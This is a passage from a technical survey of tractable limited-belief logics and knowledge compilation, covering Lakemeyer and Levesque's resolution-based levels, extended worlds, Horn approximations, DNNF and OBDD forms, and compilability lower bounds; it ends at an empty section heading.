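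The method also works for logics that tolerate contradictions. D'Agostino and Solares-Rojas apply it to first-degree entailment, also called tautological entailment, in *Tractable depth-bounded approximations to FDE and its satellites*. With Belnap's four values, learning that a sentence is not told true does not settle whether it is told false, so the agent has two separate questions to split on and the system has two branching rules. Its semantics has five values, with non-deterministic tables. The same construction, with small changes, covers two related three-valued logics.

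This hierarchy addresses Vardi's objection that Levesque's agents are perfect reasoners in relevance logic. An agent limited to a fixed depth finds only some tautological entailments, and it can find them in polynomial time.

D’Agostino, Larese and Modgil (2025) later addressed quantifiers in *Extending Depth-Bounded Reasoning to First-order Logic*, which outlines an informational semantics for "every" and "some", natural deduction rules and a hierarchy of approximations. Liu and colleagues designed their levels for KBs with quantifiers from the start.

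### Belief operators and consequence relations

The logics of Liu, Lakemeyer, Levesque and their successors contain sentences about belief, so they can express that an agent does not believe φ at level 1, or distinguish between believing that someone is compatible with Carol and believing it of a particular person. D'Agostino's hierarchy consists of consequence relations, which connect premises to conclusions and contain no sentences about belief. But it allows any propositional sentence as a premise, whereas a setup can contain only clauses.

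They also differ in what the agent may split on: a stored clause, a literal or the value of a term in one line of work, and any sentence in the virtual space in the other. Applying the definitions to the same small examples gives the following lowest levels or depths:

| Premises | Conclusion | Dalal | Liu and colleagues | Lakemeyer and Levesque | D’Agostino |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garage KB | r | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
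| p ∨ q | q ∨ p | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| None | p ∨ ¬p | 0 | never | 1 | 1 |
| p | (p ∧ q) ∨ (p ∧ ¬q) | not a clause | never | 1 | 1 |
| The four clauses | d | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The two "never" entries occur because the agent can split only on clauses stored in its KB. With this restriction, it doesn't have to guess which assumption might help. If it can split on any literal or sentence, every propositional consequence has a level, but the agent has more candidates to try at each step.

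## Belief in levels, measured by rounds of resolution

The hierarchies based on case splits have two limitations when sentences contain quantifiers. A proper⁺ KB can't express that some parcel is fragile without naming the parcel, and an agent may never come to believe a quantified sentence that its KB entails. Lakemeyer and Levesque (2019), in *A Tractable, Expressive, and Eventually Complete First-Order Logic of Limited Belief*, removed both by measuring effort in rounds of resolution instead of nested splits. Their agent can store any first-order sentence and eventually believes everything its KB entails. If the sentences are short, it can also work out what it believes at a fixed level in polynomial time. As far as they knew, no earlier model of belief, including their own, had all these properties.

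### Rounds instead of steps

Lakemeyer and Levesque treat clauses as sets of literals and resolve all pairs of clauses at once. This avoids a dependence on notation that Levesque had criticised in 1984. They rejected the obvious limit, stopping a theorem prover after k steps, because the prover might need an extra step to get from α ∧ β to β ∧ α. The agent could then believe one at level k but not the other.

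For a set of clauses C, let RP(C) be C together with every clause that a single resolution step derives from two members of C. Repeating this k times gives RPᵏ(C). Robinson, who introduced resolution in 1965, had already defined the same sequence. The agent believes a clause at level k in either of two cases:

- The clause contains both an atom and its negation.
- The clause contains all the literals of some clause in RPᵏ(C).

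It believes any other sentence without quantifiers at level k if it believes every clause of the sentence's CNF at that level. For the garage KB, the rounds go as follows:

- Level 0: p ∨ q, ¬p ∨ r and ¬q ∨ r, the stored clauses.
- Level 1: q ∨ r and p ∨ r are new.
- Level 2: r is new.

The agent therefore believes at level 2 that the garage is empty, although a single case split was enough in the earlier logics. Even one step of unit propagation now raises the level by one. But some conclusions that required splits are now believed at level 0. An agent that stores only p believes (p ∧ q) ∨ (p ∧ ¬q) at level 0, because the clauses of this sentence are p, p ∨ q, p ∨ ¬q and q ∨ ¬q. The agent of Liu and colleagues never believes it.

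Each round combines clauses in pairs, so a clause that first appears at level k depends on at most 2ᵏ stored clauses. The agent can still resolve a long chain of implications in few rounds, because it joins neighbouring links all along the chain in the same round. Given one fact and a chain of 1,023 implications that starts from it, the agent derives the final conclusion at level 10.

### Extended worlds

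In their 2020 paper, Lakemeyer and Levesque called the clause-based definition "not very compelling from a semantic point of view" and replaced it with one based on possible worlds. Ordinary worlds are too coarse because they can't distinguish an agent that stores {p, ¬p ∨ q} from one that also stores q.

An extended world gives each atom the value 0, 1 or ∗, where ∗ means that the world supports both the truth and the falsity of the atom. An extended world is thus one of Levesque's situations in which every atom is true, false or both, and the rules for longer sentences are the same as for situations. Below, "supports φ" means "supports the truth of φ".

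Without the "neither" value, every extended world supports p ∨ ¬p, so an agent believes tautologies without having to derive them. Lakemeyer and Levesque accepted this because tautologies are easy to recognise in CNF.

The agent's epistemic state e is a set of extended worlds, and the agent believes a sentence at level 0 if every world in e supports it. The world with p = ∗ and q = 0 supports p and ¬p ∨ q but not q, so it can be in the state of an agent that stores {p, ¬p ∨ q}, but not if the agent also stores q. Belief at level 0 is the same as Schaerf and Cadoli's S-3 entailment with an empty S.

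If a KB classically entails φ, the agent always believes at level 0 the weaker sentence that φ is true or some atom is both true and false. In the garage example, this sentence is r ∨ (p ∧ ¬p) ∨ (q ∧ ¬q). The agent reaches a higher level by ruling out the contradictory alternatives.

To describe what an agent does not believe, the logic needs a further operator. B₀p means that the agent believes at least p, and it may believe q too. The operator O, for "only believes", excludes anything extra. Oφ is true when e contains every extended world that supports φ and no others. From Op it follows that the agent does not believe q at level 0, because e then includes worlds in which q is 0. A designer can now express "an agent whose whole KB is this one believes φ at level k" as a single sentence:

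$$O\,\mathit{KB} \supset B_k\,\varphi$$

### Eliminating worlds

An agent reaches the next level by discarding some of the worlds that contain a ∗. To select them, the logic uses the unsupported literals of a world w, written U(w). These are the literals that w does not support:

$$U(w) = \{\,p \mid w[p] = 0\,\} \cup \{\,\neg p \mid w[p] = 1\,\}$$

An atom with the value ∗ adds nothing to U(w), because w supports both the atom and its negation.

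The state e eliminates w if some atom p has the value ∗ in every world w′ in e with U(w) ⊆ U(w′). We can think of U(w) as the hypothesis that certain literals are not true. If every world in e that fits the hypothesis makes p both true and false, the hypothesis depends on a contradiction about p, and the agent drops w. The successor state S(e) contains the worlds that remain. The agent believes φ at level k if every world in Sᵏ(e), the state after k rounds, supports φ.

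*A Logic of Limited Belief with Introspection Based on Possible Worlds* (Lakemeyer and Levesque, 2026) extends the logic to beliefs about beliefs. It illustrates elimination with a state of four worlds. All four support (p ∨ q) ∧ (¬p ∨ q), which classically entails q.

| p | q | Unsupported literals | Worlds in e that fit them | Eliminated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | p, ¬q | only this one | no |
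| 1 | 1 | ¬p, ¬q | only this one | no |
| ∗ | 0 | q | only this one | yes, because p is ∗ |
| ∗ | ∗ | none | all four | no |

The world in the third row does not support q, so the agent does not believe q at level 0. The state eliminates this world because it is the only one that does not support q and it makes p both true and false. The last world has two ∗ values but remains because the first world fits the same empty hypothesis without a contradiction about either atom. All three remaining worlds support q, so the agent believes q at level 1.

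An agent that only believes (p ∨ q) ∧ (¬p ∨ q) starts with seven worlds, since three more support the sentence. Its state again eliminates only the world where p = ∗ and q = 0.

### Why elimination matches resolution

The definition of elimination doesn't mention clauses, but it has the same effect as resolution. Lakemeyer and Levesque proved that if e is the set of all extended worlds that support a set of clauses C, then for every k:

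$$S^k(e) = \{\,w \mid w \text{ supports every clause in } RP^k(C)\,\}$$

It is enough to prove this for one round, because RP(C) is itself a set of clauses and the same argument applies to each later round.

Suppose first that a world w in e fails to support some clause in RP(C). That clause must come from resolving two members of C, say p ∨ b and ¬p ∨ d, to get b ∨ d. Since w does not support b ∨ d, all the literals in b and d are in U(w). Any world w′ in e that fits U(w) therefore supports neither b nor d. But w′ supports both original clauses, so it must support both p and ¬p. Thus p is ∗ in every such w′, so e eliminates w.

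Now suppose that w supports every clause in RP(C). To show that w survives, we need to find, for each atom p, a world in e that fits U(w) and in which p is not ∗. If p is 0 or 1 in w, then w itself will do. If p is ∗, we change only that value:

- Set p to 1 if C contains a clause p ∨ b such that w does not support b.
- Otherwise, set p to 0.

The new world fits U(w), because replacing ∗ with 0 or 1 can only add an unsupported literal. It also belongs to e, because it still supports every clause in C:

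- The change does not affect clauses without p or ¬p.
- A clause p ∨ b can lose support only if w does not support b, and in that case we set p to 1.
- A clause ¬p ∨ d can lose support only if we set p to 1. We did so because of some clause p ∨ b such that w does not support b. But w supports the resolvent b ∨ d, so it supports d, and so does the new world.

The garage example shows the two processes side by side. Of the 27 extended worlds for three atoms, 19 support the KB, and only three of those do not support r:

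| p | q | r | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ∗ | 0 | eliminated in round 1, when resolution derives p ∨ r |
| ∗ | 0 | 0 | eliminated in round 1, when resolution derives q ∨ r |
| ∗ | ∗ | 0 | eliminated in round 2, when resolution derives r |

The third world survives the first round because the other two still fit the hypothesis that r is not true. One of them gives p the value 0 and the other gives q the value 0, so neither atom is ∗ in all three. Once those two worlds have been removed, the third can be removed too.

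The theorem justifies resolution in terms of truth and shows that the levels don't depend on how the KB is written as clauses. It is less convincing as an account of effort, because the main reason to count one round of elimination as one unit of reasoning is that it matches a round of resolution.

### The five properties

Lakemeyer and Levesque list five properties that they want from a logic of limited belief. For sentences without quantifiers, the first four follow quickly from the definitions and the theorem:

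- Expressiveness: the KB can be any sentence φ, and an agent that only believes φ believes it at level 0.
- Cumulativity: an agent that believes φ at level k also believes it at level k + 1, because elimination only removes worlds.
- Soundness: the agent believes only what its KB entails. Ordinary worlds contain no ∗, so no state ever eliminates them. Every ordinary world in which the KB is true therefore remains at every level, and supports whatever the agent believes.
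- Eventual completeness: if the KB entails φ, the agent believes φ at some level. This relies on the completeness of resolution. If C entails a clause that is not a tautology, a finite number of rounds derives the clause or some part of it.
- Tractability: for a fixed level, the agent can compute its beliefs in time polynomial in the size of the KB, under the conditions below.

An agent with a contradictory KB starts to believe everything only at the level where resolution derives the empty clause, which eliminates all remaining worlds. Lakemeyer and Levesque imagine a KB whose contradiction appears at level 17, so that the agent believes an unrelated atom q at that level but not at level 16. A SAT solver might find the contradiction, but it wouldn't give the level.

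Belief at each level is also closed under the usual rearrangements, so the agent can reorder or regroup the parts of a conjunction or disjunction, distribute one over the other, and move negations inwards without going up a level. To get from p and ¬p ∨ q to q by modus ponens, however, it has to go up a level.

### When a level is tractable

Suppose that the KB is a conjunction of N sentences. The tractability theorem assumes that some constant c limits three things: the level k, the length of each sentence in the KB, and the length of the query. Under these conditions, the following procedure takes time polynomial in N:

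1. Convert the query and each sentence in the KB to CNF.
2. Apply k rounds of resolution to the KB's clauses.
3. Check that each clause of the query is a tautology or contains all the literals of some clause from step 2.

The agent needs to do the second step only once, and can do it before any query arrives.

A KB may thus contain a million sentences, provided that none of them is long, because converting a long sentence to CNF can produce exponentially many clauses. For example, (p₁ ∧ q₁) ∨ … ∨ (pₙ ∧ qₙ) turns into 2ⁿ clauses, one for each way of choosing pᵢ or qᵢ from every pair.

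The limit on the query is necessary even when the KB is empty. Every extended world supports every classical tautology, so an agent with an empty KB believes exactly the tautologies at level 0. Recognising tautologies is coNP-complete when queries can be of any length.

The limit on k matters because the number of clauses can grow very quickly. With m clauses, there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs to resolve. Each pair yields at most one useful clause, since two clauses that conflict on more than one atom produce only tautologies, which the agent can discard. A round therefore turns m clauses into at most m + m(m − 1)/2, which is never more than m². Squaring the number k times gives a bound of

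$$m^{2^k}.$$

| Level | Bound on the number of clauses | With 1,000 stored clauses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | m | 10³ |
| 1 | m² | 10⁶ |
| 2 | m⁴ | 10¹² |
| 3 | m⁸ | 10²⁴ |
| 5 | m³² | 10⁹⁶ |

For any fixed k, the bound is a polynomial in m, as the theorem requires. But its exponent doubles with each level, whereas each further nested split only multiplies the work by the number of candidates for splitting. The table shows the worst case, but in a large KB most pairs of clauses have no atom in common, so the actual numbers should be much smaller. Even so, Robinson thought computing resolution round by round would be very inefficient.

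Clauses also become longer. Resolving two clauses with L literals each can produce a clause with 2L − 2, so three-literal clauses can grow to 2ᵏ + 2 literals after k rounds.

### Storing and querying quantified sentences

The definition of level 0 can't cover quantifiers as it stands, because every extended world would support every valid first-order sentence, and belief would be undecidable even at level 0. Lakemeyer and Levesque solve this by removing the quantifiers, using different rules for the KB and the query.

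The agent uses Skolemization to remove each "there exists" from the KB, replacing the unknown object with a new name. "Some parcel is fragile" becomes Fragile(a), where the name a appears nowhere else. If the unknown object can depend on another object, the agent uses a new function symbol instead. "Every parcel has a destination" becomes Destination(x, g(x)), where x can be any parcel and g(x) is its destination. The agent can therefore store that some parcel is fragile without naming one it knows. It doesn't come to believe that parcel 40 is fragile, because nothing connects a with parcel 40.

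In the query, the agent instead replaces each "for all" with a new name or function. To show that every parcel is insured, it has to show Insured(b) for a new name b. Since b doesn't appear in the KB, the agent can do this only if the KB supports the general claim.

The query may still contain "there exists" variables. At level k, the agent can try up to k + 1 substitutions of terms for these variables, and it believes the query if it believes the disjunction of the results. The level therefore limits both the rounds of resolution and the number of substitutions. By Herbrand's theorem, a finite number of substitutions is enough whenever the query follows, but the theorem gives no limit on that number in advance.

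The valid sentence from the opening section, ∃x∀y(P(y) ∨ ¬P(x)), where P(x) means "x took the car", shows how this works. Removing "for all y" gives

$$P(f(x)) \vee \neg P(x).$$

Here f(x) is like an opponent's reply to the agent's choice of x, since it stands for any person the opponent might put forward as not having taken the car. At level 0, the agent can make only one choice, say a. The result is P(f(a)) ∨ ¬P(a), which some worlds do not support, because a may have taken the car while f(a) did not. At level 1, the agent can make a second choice, and it picks the opponent's reply, f(a):

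$$P(f(a)) \vee \neg P(a) \vee P(f(f(a))) \vee \neg P(f(a))$$

This clause contains both P(f(a)) and its negation, so the agent believes the sentence at level 1, even with an empty KB. In Lakemeyer and Levesque's 2014 logic, the agent never believes it. In the present logic, the agent can refer to "whoever the opponent names" without identifying that person.

Because substitutions count toward the level, an agent can believe two quantified sentences at some level without believing their conjunction at that level. Suppose the KB contains "Ann or Bob has the car" and "Ann or Bob has the keys". At level 1, the agent believes that someone has the car and that someone has the keys, because it can substitute both names in each sentence. The conjunction has two variables, and there are four possible pairs of people, so the agent needs four substitutions and believes the conjunction only at level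 3. If two sentences have no quantifiers, an agent that believes both at some level always believes their conjunction at the same level.

### Resolving clauses that contain variables

A stored clause with variables, such as ¬Fragile(x) ∨ Insured(x), represents infinitely many instances. The agent can't resolve them one by one, so it works with the variables directly. For example, it matches Fragile(x) with Fragile(a) and derives Insured(a) in one step. Robinson proved that this takes no extra rounds. Any clause the agent could derive from the instances in n rounds is an instance of a clause it can derive from the original clauses in n rounds.

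Equality needs separate treatment, because an extended world may give any value to a sentence such as "parcel 41 is parcel 40". Lakemeyer and Levesque add the laws of equality to the KB, and the fact that different standard names refer to different things. The agent reasons with these additions as with any other clauses. If it stores "every parcel other than parcel 40 is insured", it needs one round to use the fact that parcel 41 is not parcel 40, so it believes at level 1 that parcel 41 is insured.

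In the 2019 logic, the agent believes this at level 0 because it ignores obviously false equalities when it compares clauses. Lakemeyer and Levesque consider the difference minor and conjecture that the two logics agree on all sentences without equality.

There are infinitely many names, so there are infinitely many facts about which names differ. For a query of length |ψ|, the agent needs only the facts about names that occur in the KB or the query, and about at most max(2ᵏ, (k + 1)·|ψ|) other names. With this restriction, the tractability theorem extends to full first-order logic under the same three conditions.

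The agent can thus determine whether it believes a query at a given level, but no algorithm can determine in general whether it believes the query at some level. Such an algorithm would decide first-order entailment, because soundness and eventual completeness make entailment equivalent to belief at some level.

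## Compiling the knowledge base in advance

In Lakemeyer and Levesque's resolution-based logic, an agent can carry out its k rounds of resolution before any query arrives and reuse the results for every query. In knowledge compilation, the agent translates its whole KB once, however long that takes, into a form that lets it answer queries in polynomial time. The answers are those of classical entailment, and the designer doesn't have to restrict what the KB may contain or choose a belief level.

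Compilation suits a KB that changes rarely and receives many queries. Marquis (2015) gives the example of a program that helps customers configure a car. The rules about which engines, colours and numbers of seats go together are the same for every customer. Each customer makes a different series of choices, and after each choice the program has to check that the factory can still build a car that fits all the choices so far. A SAT solver usually does this quickly, but nobody can guarantee its response time. Renault's configuration tool relies on compilation, according to *A Distributed Framework for Compiling and Reasoning with d-DNNF* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026).

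Compilation pays for itself once the agent has received enough queries. The break-even number is

$$\frac{\text{compilation time}}{\text{time per query before} - \text{time per query after}}.$$

In *Knowledge Compilation and Theory Approximation*, Kautz and Selman (1996) report timings for randomly generated KBs. With 200 atoms, compilation took about 3,900 seconds. A batch of 1,000 two-literal queries then took 55 seconds instead of 12,962, a saving of 12.9 seconds per query, so compilation broke even after about 300 queries. With 75 atoms, compilation took about 360 seconds but saved 0.2 seconds per query, so it broke even after about 1,700. The larger KBs needed fewer queries to break even because the solver's time per query grew faster than the compilation time.

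### Prime implicates

The oldest compiled form is a list of the strongest clauses that a KB entails. An implicate is any clause that the KB entails. It is prime if the KB does not also entail a shorter clause made up of some of its literals. The garage KB, with p for "Ann took the car", q for "Bob took the car" and r for "the garage is empty", has two prime implicates:

- p ∨ q
- r

The stored clause ¬p ∨ r is an implicate but not a prime one, because r alone is also an implicate. To find the prime implicates, the agent can apply resolution until no new clauses appear, then delete every clause that contains all the literals of another.

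A query clause follows from the KB exactly when it contains all the literals of some prime implicate, or contains both an atom and its negation. The first test is the clause comparison that Levesque used for explicit belief. It misses r on the original garage KB, but on the compiled KB the two tests together find every clause that follows.

The list can be enormous. Kautz and Selman illustrate this with four rules about academics:

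- Anyone who is a computer scientist, a philosopher and a psychologist is a cognitive scientist.
- Anyone who reads McCarthy is a computer scientist or a cognitive scientist.
- Anyone who reads Dennett is a philosopher or a cognitive scientist.
- Anyone who reads Kosslyn is a psychologist or a cognitive scientist.

In the first rule, resolution can replace "computer scientist" with "reads McCarthy", and it can do the same for the other two professions. Each profession can be kept or replaced, so the KB entails eight versions of the rule, all of them prime. With 30 professions, 31 rules would produce more than a billion prime implicates.

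An agent may not need every prime implicate. Marquis describes compilers that add only the clauses needed for unit propagation to derive every literal that follows, whatever further literals the agent assumes. For the garage KB, adding r is enough. Some KBs with exponentially many prime implicates need no additions, but others need exponentially many additions.

### Horn approximations

Kautz and Selman wanted to compile KBs into Horn clauses, which an agent can query in linear time. An exact translation is often impossible. For instance, no set of Horn clauses is equivalent to p ∨ q. Kautz and Selman therefore approximate the KB with two Horn KBs, one weaker and one stronger.

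An upper bound is true in every case where the original KB is true, and perhaps in others, so it entails no more than the original. A lower bound is true only in cases where the original is true, so it entails at least as much. For the garage KB, the best upper bound is r. The KB has two best lower bounds, p ∧ r and q ∧ r, neither of which is weaker than the other. A vivid KB, which fixes the truth value of every atom, is an extreme lower bound that leaves only one case.

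To find out whether a query follows, the agent uses the bounds like this:

1. If the upper bound entails the query, the query follows.
2. If the lower bound does not entail the query, the query does not follow.
3. Otherwise, the agent answers "unknown" or turns to a full reasoner.

Here "unknown" means that the agent has not determined whether the query follows. With p ∧ r as the lower bound, four queries give these results:

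| Query | Does r entail it? | Does p ∧ r entail it? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | yes | yes | follows |
| q | no | no | does not follow |
| p | no | yes | unknown |
| p ∨ q | no | yes | unknown |

The other lower bound, q ∧ r, would show that p does not follow. It would not settle whether p ∨ q follows, because both lower bounds entail p ∨ q. Kautz and Selman proved that a KB is equivalent to the disjunction of all its best lower bounds. An agent that had them all could therefore conclude that p ∨ q follows, but a KB can have exponentially many best lower bounds.

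A compiler finds a lower bound by keeping only one unnegated atom in each non-Horn clause and searching for the choices that give the weakest result. This lower bound is never longer than the original KB. The best upper bound consists of the Horn prime implicates, which the compiler can find by resolution while skipping pairs of Horn clauses. If the agent interrupts either search, it can use the bound found so far.

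The same idea works for the frame languages FL and FL⁻. Suppose a designer describes a person whose male friends are all doctors with a specialty. This description needs the RESTR operator, which makes subsumption intractable. Its best upper bound in FL⁻ is "person", and its best lower bound is "person whose friends are all doctors with a specialty".

Kautz and Selman measured how often bounds settle a query, using 40 randomly generated KBs of three-literal clauses. The KBs had about 4.3 clauses per atom, the ratio at which such KBs are hardest for solvers. For simplicity, they used bounds made only of literals, which are weaker than the best Horn bounds. These bounds settled between 66% and 88% of random queries with two or three literals, and a solver answered the rest.

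They found the result surprising, since random KBs have no obvious structure for a compiler to exploit. The explanation may be that each KB already settled about two-thirds of the atoms, as the upper bound for 200 atoms typically contained 132 literals. An agent whose KB leaves most atoms open would probably need the solver more often.

Upper bounds can also become too large. All eight versions of the rule about cognitive scientists are Horn clauses, so the upper bound must represent all of them. In this example, adding new atoms solves the problem. Suppose the designer defines a "computer science buff" as anyone who is a computer scientist or reads McCarthy, and defines philosophy and psychology buffs in the same way. A single rule about the three kinds of buff then replaces all eight versions, and the size of the upper bound grows linearly with the number of professions.

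### From clauses to circuits

Compilers can often save more space by not using clauses at all. *A Knowledge Compilation Map*, a 2002 survey by Darwiche and Marquis, treats each of more than a dozen compiled forms as a restricted kind of circuit. The circuits are in negation normal form (NNF), which means they use "and" and "or" freely but apply "not" only to atoms. A circuit stores a repeated part only once, and its size is the number of connections between its parts.

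A compiler can build a circuit from the garage KB by splitting on p. If p is true, r must be true and q can have either value. If p is false, both q and r must be true. The result is:

$$(p \wedge r) \vee (\neg p \wedge q \wedge r)$$

This circuit has two useful properties:

- Decomposability: the parts of each conjunction have no atoms in common.
- Determinism: no two parts of a disjunction can be true together.

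A decomposable NNF circuit is a DNNF, and one that is also deterministic is a d-DNNF. The original garage KB is not decomposable, because its clauses share atoms. An ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD) is a d-DNNF built entirely from tests of the form "if x then α, otherwise β", in which every path tests the atoms in the same order.

Splitting on atoms always produces both properties. After assuming x, the compiler replaces x with "true" in the rest of the KB, so x no longer occurs there. The two branches can't both be true because one contains x and the other ¬x. Marquis notes that several compiled forms correspond to records of a SAT solver's search. Belief levels limit how deeply an agent may nest case splits, whereas a compiler makes as many splits as it needs and stores the results. It saves space by recognising subproblems it has already solved and by separately compiling parts of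 the KB that share no atoms.

### Answering a query from a DNNF

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Compilation Meets Logical Separability*, give a simple recursive procedure for checking whether a circuit entails a clause that does not contain both an atom and its negation:

- A literal entails the clause if it is one of the clause's literals.
- A conjunction entails the clause if at least one of its parts does.
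- A disjunction entails the clause if all of its parts do.

Suppose the query is p ∨ q, "Ann or Bob took the car". The agent examines the compiled garage KB from the inside out:

1. In p ∧ r, the literal p is in the query, so this conjunction entails it.
2. In ¬p ∧ q ∧ r, the literal q is in the query, so this conjunction entails it too.
3. Both parts of the disjunction entail the query, so the KB does.

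If the query is p alone, step 2 fails, because none of ¬p, q and r is in the query. The KB therefore doesn't entail p. The agent visits each part of the circuit once, so the check takes time polynomial in the size of the circuit and the query.

The rule for conjunctions needs decomposability. Suppose no part of a conjunction entails the clause on its own. Then for each part there is a case where the part is true and all the clause's literals are false. In a decomposable conjunction, the parts have no atoms in common, so these cases can be combined into one that makes the whole conjunction true and the clause false. If the parts share atoms, the cases may conflict. For example, none of the three clauses in the original garage KB entails r on its own, but together they do.

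Levesque introduced the term "logically separable" for conjunctions that entail a clause only if one of their parts does. Qiu and colleagues point out that lists of prime implicates have this property too, although they are not usually decomposable. Logical separability therefore explains why both prime implicates and decomposable forms are tractable.

Determinism also lets the agent count the cases in which a KB is true. In the garage circuit, p ∧ r covers two cases because q can be true or false, and ¬p ∧ q ∧ r covers one. The total is three, which matches the truth table. Without determinism, the agent might count the same case twice.

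### Choosing a compiled form

A designer who only needs answers to clause queries can use any of these forms, but many applications need other operations. The table summarises part of Darwiche and Marquis's map. "Yes" means that a polynomial-time algorithm exists, and "no" means that none exists unless P = NP. Forgetting an atom means removing it while keeping everything the KB entails about the other atoms.

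| Form | Clause queries | Counting cases | Testing equivalence | Conjoining two KBs | Forgetting atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNF | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Prime implicates | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| DNNF | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| d-DNNF | yes | yes | open in 2002 | no | no |
| OBDD, fixed order | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

Running time depends on the size of the compiled KB, so a designer must also consider succinctness. One form is at least as succinct as another if it can express everything the other can with at most a polynomial increase in size. Under a standard complexity assumption, DNNF is strictly more succinct than d-DNNF, which is strictly more succinct than OBDD. Darwiche and Marquis advise designers to list the operations they need and then choose the most succinct form that supports them all.

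CNF does not fit into this ranking because either a CNF or an OBDD can be exponentially larger than the other, depending on the statement. Bova (2015), in *Knowledge Compilation*, compares them using the statement that an odd number of n atoms are true. Changing the value of any one atom changes whether the statement is true, so every non-tautological clause it entails must mention all n atoms. For 30 atoms, a CNF therefore needs 2²⁹ clauses, about 537 million. An OBDD of size 61 is enough, because it only has to record whether the number of true atoms so far is odd or even.

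Researchers are still looking for forms between OBDD and d-DNNF. Sentential decision diagrams, or SDDs, generalise OBDDs by replacing the order of the atoms with a tree that determines how conjunctions may divide them. *Proof Systems Based on Structured Circuits* (2026) explains that an agent can check in polynomial time whether one SDD entails another if both use the same tree. Structured d-DNNFs follow the same kind of tree and can be strictly more succinct than SDDs, but they do not support negation and disjunction in polynomial time. Vinall-Smeeth proved the result on negation in *Structured d-DNNF Is Not Closed Under Negation* (2024). Darwiche and Marquis had left the corresponding question open for d-DNNFs in general.

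If a compiler uses a fixed variable order and removes redundant parts, equivalent KBs have identical OBDDs, which makes equivalence easy to test. *A canonical generalization of OBDD* (2026) presents a broader class of circuits that also has a unique form for each KB.

### Why some KBs have no small compiled form

Kautz and Selman proved that no compiled form can be both small for every KB and tractable for clause queries, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. Their proof uses a single KB to represent every satisfiability problem of a given size.

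Take n atoms, and let c₁, c₂ and so on be all the three-literal clauses that they allow. For each clause cᵢ, add a new atom sᵢ, which acts as a switch. The KB consists of all the clauses

$$\neg s_i \vee c_i,$$

which mean "if switch i is on, then cᵢ is true".

Now let F be any set of three-literal clauses over the n atoms. The corresponding query is the disjunction of ¬sᵢ for all the clauses in F, which means "at least one of F's switches is off". F is unsatisfiable exactly when the KB entails this query:

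- Suppose F is satisfiable. Take a case in which all its clauses are true, turn on its switches and turn off all the others. The KB is then true and the query is false, so the KB does not entail the query.
- Suppose the KB does not entail the query. Then there is a case in which the KB is true and all of F's switches are on. Every clause in F must be true in that case, so F is satisfiable.

The KB depends only on n, the number of atoms, so an agent could use the same compiled KB to test any set F of three-literal clauses over those atoms. For 100 atoms, the compiled KB would have to represent 1,293,600 clauses.

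Suppose that every KB had a compiled form of polynomial size that let an algorithm answer clause queries in polynomial time. Then, for each n, an algorithm could use the compiled form of a single KB as a hint to solve every three-literal satisfiability problem over n atoms in polynomial time. P/poly is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time with such a hint, which must have polynomial length and depend only on the size of the input. Because three-literal satisfiability is NP-complete, every problem in NP would be in P/poly.

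That could be true even if P ≠ NP, since computing the hints may be infeasible. But Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved in 1980 that if it is true, the polynomial hierarchy, a series of increasingly large complexity classes above NP and coNP, collapses to its second level. Complexity theorists consider such a collapse very unlikely.

The proof covers every possible data structure and places no limit on compilation time. It also applies to Horn upper bounds, because the query is a Horn clause (it contains only negated atoms) and the best upper bound entails exactly the same Horn clauses as the original KB. Adding atoms such as "computer science buff" therefore can't always make the upper bound small.

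For testing consistency alone, however, Qiu and colleagues describe a form that is as succinct as NNF and allows the test in polynomial time. A compiler can replace each inconsistent KB with "false" and leave the others unchanged. The form is of little use to an agent, which needs to test a fixed KB for consistency only once.

The proof also requires long queries, with one literal for each clause in F. If queries are clauses with at most three literals, an agent can store the answer to every query. With 200 atoms, there are about 10.6 million such queries, so a table of yes-or-no answers would take about 1.3 megabytes, though computing it might take a very long time.

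Long queries arise naturally when an agent collects evidence. To find out whether r follows from the KB and the observations e₁ to eₘ, the agent can ask whether the KB entails

$$\neg e_1 \vee \dots \vee \neg e_m \vee r.$$

Each observation adds a literal. In the car example, each of the customer's choices lengthens the query in the same way.

### Compilability classes

Marco Cadoli, Francesco Donini, Paolo Liberatore and Marco Schaerf developed a general theory of which problems compilation can make easier. They divide the input into a fixed part, such as the KB, and a varying part, such as the query. Marquis defines their main classes as follows, where C is an ordinary complexity class:

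- A problem is in comp-C if a compiler can replace the fixed part with a data structure of polynomial size so that the remaining problem is in C.
- A problem is in nu-comp-C if the same is true when the data structure may also depend on the length of the varying part. The prefix "nu" stands for "non-uniform".

Neither definition limits how long compilation can take. Answering queries of at most three literals is in comp-P, because the agent can store the answers in a table. When clause queries can be of any length, answering them is complete for nu-comp-coNP, which means it is among the hardest problems in that class. If it were in nu-comp-P, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. Researchers have used these classes to study many other tasks, including diagnosis, planning and belief revision.

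These results describe the worst case over all KBs, but a designer usually has one KB to compile. Marquis points out that compilation may work well for that KB even if it doesn't make the general problem easier.

### Exponential size without a conjecture

Researchers can prove, without assuming anything about P and NP, that some KBs require exponential size in specific forms such as DNNF. De Colnet (2022) proves this for two kinds of KB in *Hard Functions in Knowledge Compilation*. The first kind, Tseitin formulas, has an atom for each edge of a graph and specifies, for each point, whether an odd or an even number of the edges meeting there are true. The second kind is a single condition on a weighted sum, such as "the parcels on the van weigh at least 500 kilograms".

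The proofs use the fact that a decomposable conjunction combines every case for one group of atoms with every case for another. *Tractable Circuits in Database Theory* (2024) observes that this is a Cartesian product in database terms. If a KB has a small DNNF, a small number of these products, or "rectangles", cover all the cases in which the KB is true. Showing that any such cover needs exponentially many rectangles therefore proves that the KB has no small DNNF.

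Both kinds of KB are easy to query in their original form, but compiling them into DNNF can make them exponentially larger. Gaussian elimination handles the parity conditions. For a weighted sum, the agent sets all the query's literals to false and checks whether the remaining atoms can still reach the required total.

Some kinds of KB always have small DNNFs. A KB can be represented as a graph with a point for each atom and a line between any two atoms that occur in the same clause. The treewidth of this graph measures how far it is from being a tree. De Colnet notes that, for any fixed limit on treewidth, the size of the smallest DNNF is polynomial in the number of atoms. A KB made up of loosely connected topics is therefore a good candidate for compilation.

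### How well compilers work

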